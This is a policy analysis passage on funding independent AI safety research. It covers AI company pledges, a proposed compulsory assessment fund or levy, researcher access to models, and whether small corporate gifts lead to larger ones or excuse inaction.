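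The pledges of 2025 and 2026 are far larger, but most of the money is for other causes. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, has made an initial commitment of $25 billion to two programmes, one on curing diseases and one on "AI resilience". *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (Beaty, 2026) reported that the foundation would grant $1 billion within a year. The resilience programme could help outside safety researchers a great deal, because OpenAI listed independent testing and foundational safety research among its aims. Even 1% of the $25 billion would be $250 million, about seven times the Alignment Project's first round. However, the foundation's early grants went to other causes. Its *Update on the People-First AI Fund* describes $50 million for community organisations and groups using AI for social purposes.

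In October 2026, Anthropic pledged shares equal to 5% of the company to a new Public Benefit Fund, and its board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by half. Canelakes valued the first 5% at about $74 billion in late November. According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the company keeps its safety research in-house because the work also has commercial value. The fund might instead donate large sums to charities or pay particular groups directly, and it could help workers harmed by AI.

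The fund could still support outside safety research, but Anthropic wholly owns it and has announced no timetable for payouts. The company's seven founders have also promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the price of the November stock market listing. Anthropic's prospectus calls these promises "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent.

A far smaller pledge, paid in cash every year, would transform the joint safety funds. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $42 Billion Loss & $518 Billion Spending Plan* (Kanchwala) reported that Anthropic had revenue of nearly $4.6 billion and an operating loss of more than $8 billion in 2025, so its operating costs were about $12.6 billion. The $42 billion loss in the headline is a poor guide to costs because most of it was a $34 billion accounting charge (Dina, 2026, *'We must pay Google the difference'*). The table also shows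 OpenAI at its third-quarter pace.

| Share of yearly costs | Anthropic, 2025 costs of $12.6 billion | OpenAI, 2026 pace of $84 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $12.6 million | $84 million |
| 1% | $126 million | $840 million |

A pledge of 0.1% of Anthropic's annual costs would exceed the $10 million that all eight AISF donors announced together. A pledge of 1% would be three and a half times the Alignment Project's first round.

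At the upper end, the field might struggle to spend the money well. The Alignment Project rejected roughly 740 applications. Funding them all at its average grant of $600,000 would cost about $440 million, a little over half of what 1% of OpenAI's costs would provide. Many of those proposals were presumably weak, so a 1% pledge would need to grow over several years and pay for training new researchers.

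Gan's work suggests a reason not to wait too long. He modelled how an AI company could divide its computing power between research, safety and customers during an 18-month period of very rapid progress. With 5% going to safety, he set the chance of catastrophe at 75%. Raising the safety share to about 15% throughout reduced it to 58%. Starting with more than a third and cutting back later reduced it to 51%, with the same effect on customers.

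These percentages follow from the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. Gan also studied a company's own computing power, not grants to outsiders. But the advantage of early spending should also apply to grants, since knowledge gained early can reduce danger for longer. If a company contributes a fixed percentage of its rising costs, most of the money arrives late. It could correct this by paying several years' contributions at the start.

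Another problem with pledges in shares is that they lose value when the company does. TechCrunch valued Anthropic's fund, its employees' share pledges and the company's matching donations at about $156 billion. Four days later, by Canelakes's calculation, a lower share price had cut that to $144 billion. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how safety funders would cope if AI companies lost 80% of their value within two years. He suspects that some independent donors are heavily invested in AI too, so money from several sources could disappear at once. One commenter thought this might not matter much, because safety funding would be less valuable in such a world.

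### Compulsory payment into a common pot

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a common AI Assessment Fund. Each large AI company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, and philanthropies could add more. An independent non-profit would run the fund, which would choose and pay the outside experts who test the companies' models. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum could start the fund by expanding the AISF.

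The main concern behind the proposed common fund was that assessors depend on the companies they assess. Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron, earned millions from it in consulting fees and ignored signs of fraud. The companies that signed the White House accord in September 2026 are to hire their own outside auditors, which creates a similar risk. With a common fund, a company couldn't reward a lenient assessor with more work. Assessors who worked with only one company would also have to rotate after a set period.

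Koivula and Tlaie estimated that each top company would pay $10 million to $50 million. Their rate would raise more now. If half of Microsoft's and Alphabet's expected capital spending for 2026 counted, the two companies would owe about $94 million for the year, more than nine times the size of the AISF. But the plan would pay for assessments, so researchers working on alignment theory would still need other funders.

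The plan does not include a law to compel payment, so a company could let its competitors pay. A government could turn the plan into a levy. Meta and xAI, which aren't listed donors to either joint fund, would then have to contribute. A levy would also remove most of the credit for generosity, because few people admire a company for paying what it legally owes. A company might still earn some policy credit by supporting the levy before it passed.

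Capital spending would be an awkward basis for a levy. Anthropic rents much of its computing power from other companies, so the charge would fall mainly on the owners of the data centres. A levy on all spending on computing would include Anthropic, which spent $7.33 billion on computing and infrastructure in 2025 and would have owed about $3.7 million at the same rate. Gan notes that the economist Charles Jones has raised the idea of funding safety research through a tax on GPUs, the chips that run most AI systems. Few companies sell these chips, so the tax should be easy to collect, but without exemptions, universities and hospitals that buy them would also pay.

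Politicians could also divert the money, or set the rate so low that the levy served mainly to reassure the public. Proposals to make AI companies share far more are already under discussion. Fortune (2026) reported that Sam Altman had met Senator Bernie Sanders to discuss a public wealth fund built from AI companies' shares. The fund would be meant to spread the profits from AI, but a government that could create it could presumably also pass a 0.05% levy.

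### Access to models and other help

Outside researchers need access as well as money to examine a model properly. Companies can let them test a model before release, study a version that hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests, or train a model further on their own data. In 2023 OpenAI let some academics train GPT-4 this way while the feature was still experimental. Wider access before release would help AISF grantees in particular, because the fund has mostly paid for research on models already in use.

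Access is also better evidence of good faith than a small payment. It may cost a company little, but outsiders could discover something embarrassing. Anthropic's prospectus suggests that the company will accept some of this risk. Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic would host embedded evaluators even if other companies did not, but would slow development only if the rest of the industry did. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI signs AI safety research deal with Poland's NASK institute* that OpenAI is working with NASK, a Polish research institute, to test advanced AI systems and find their weaknesses.

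The drawback is that a company usually decides who gets access and can withdraw it later. METR's assessment of Anthropic showed that evaluators may see important evidence but be unable to publish it. Wider access also increases the risk of theft or misuse, so some limits are reasonable. Koivula and Tlaie suggest secure test environments and a protected way for assessors to report interference, with penalties for companies that retaliate.

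Free credits raise fewer security problems, but they may win the developer future customers as well as fund good research. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the company's own product, for safety research on models that anyone can download. Scorecards shouldn't convert all this help into dollars. They would be more informative if they recorded what researchers could do with a model, how long they had access, and whether the company could stop them from publishing.

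### Would companies stop making small gifts?

If a small gift earned little praise, a company might decide to give nothing. Without OpenAI's gift, for example, about six of the roughly 12 projects it supports would have gone unfunded, even if other funders had paid for the rest.

But one company that gave more could make up for several that stopped. The four companies behind the AISF together contributed at most $10 million. If three had given nothing and the fourth had given the equivalent of 0.1% of Anthropic's 2025 costs, the fund would have received $12.6 million. Nobody knows whether companies would respond this way, so the case depends partly on whether small gifts tend to grow without any new incentive.

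Psychologists have found that small steps can lead to larger ones. In *Compliance Without Pressure* (1966), Freedman and Fraser asked Californian householders to put a large, ugly sign about safe driving on their front lawns. Only 17% agreed when this was the first request, compared with 76% of those first asked to display a tiny sign on the same subject. But householders are a poor model for a company with a finance department, and the second request came only about two weeks after the first.

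AI developers' giving so far provides little evidence that small gifts lead to larger ones. No company has announced new money for the AISF since 2023. OpenAI's foundation announced its $25 billion commitment in October 2025, four months before OpenAI's gift to the Alignment Project, so the gift can't have led to it. The two research gifts OpenAI announced in autumn 2026 were smaller than the one in February. Anthropic's giving has grown greatly, but so has the value of its shares. Rao (2026), in *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund*, noted that the company was preparing for its stock market listing amid increasingly negative public reactions to AI. If public pressure contributed to that pledge, criticism of small gifts might lead to larger ones.

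There is better evidence that modest measures can excuse inaction. Malhotra and colleagues found that voluntary programmes reduced people's support for stricter rules. Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can create an "illusion" of significant action when a company has changed nothing. Eleven of the 16 companies they scored earned no points for protecting their models from theft, although all 16 had promised to do so. Some of the eleven may have taken precautions without publishing them, but signing the commitment didn't lead them to show the public any progress.

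Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein's *Nudging Out Support for a Carbon Tax* (2019) suggests that honest information can reduce this problem. In six experiments, people supported a carbon tax less when they could also choose a minor measure that enrolled households in green energy by default. The effect disappeared when the researchers disclosed how little the minor measure would achieve and made the tax seem less costly, and support for the minor measure did not fall. If people respond to safety funds the same way, publishing the size of a contribution could keep them from overrating it without turning them against it.

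AISI could test the fear that disclosure drives donors away by publishing every company's contribution to its next grant programme. If companies still paid, that fear would look exaggerated. If several withdrew, AISI could publish ranges instead, such as "under £1 million", which would still let outsiders tell a token gift from a large one.
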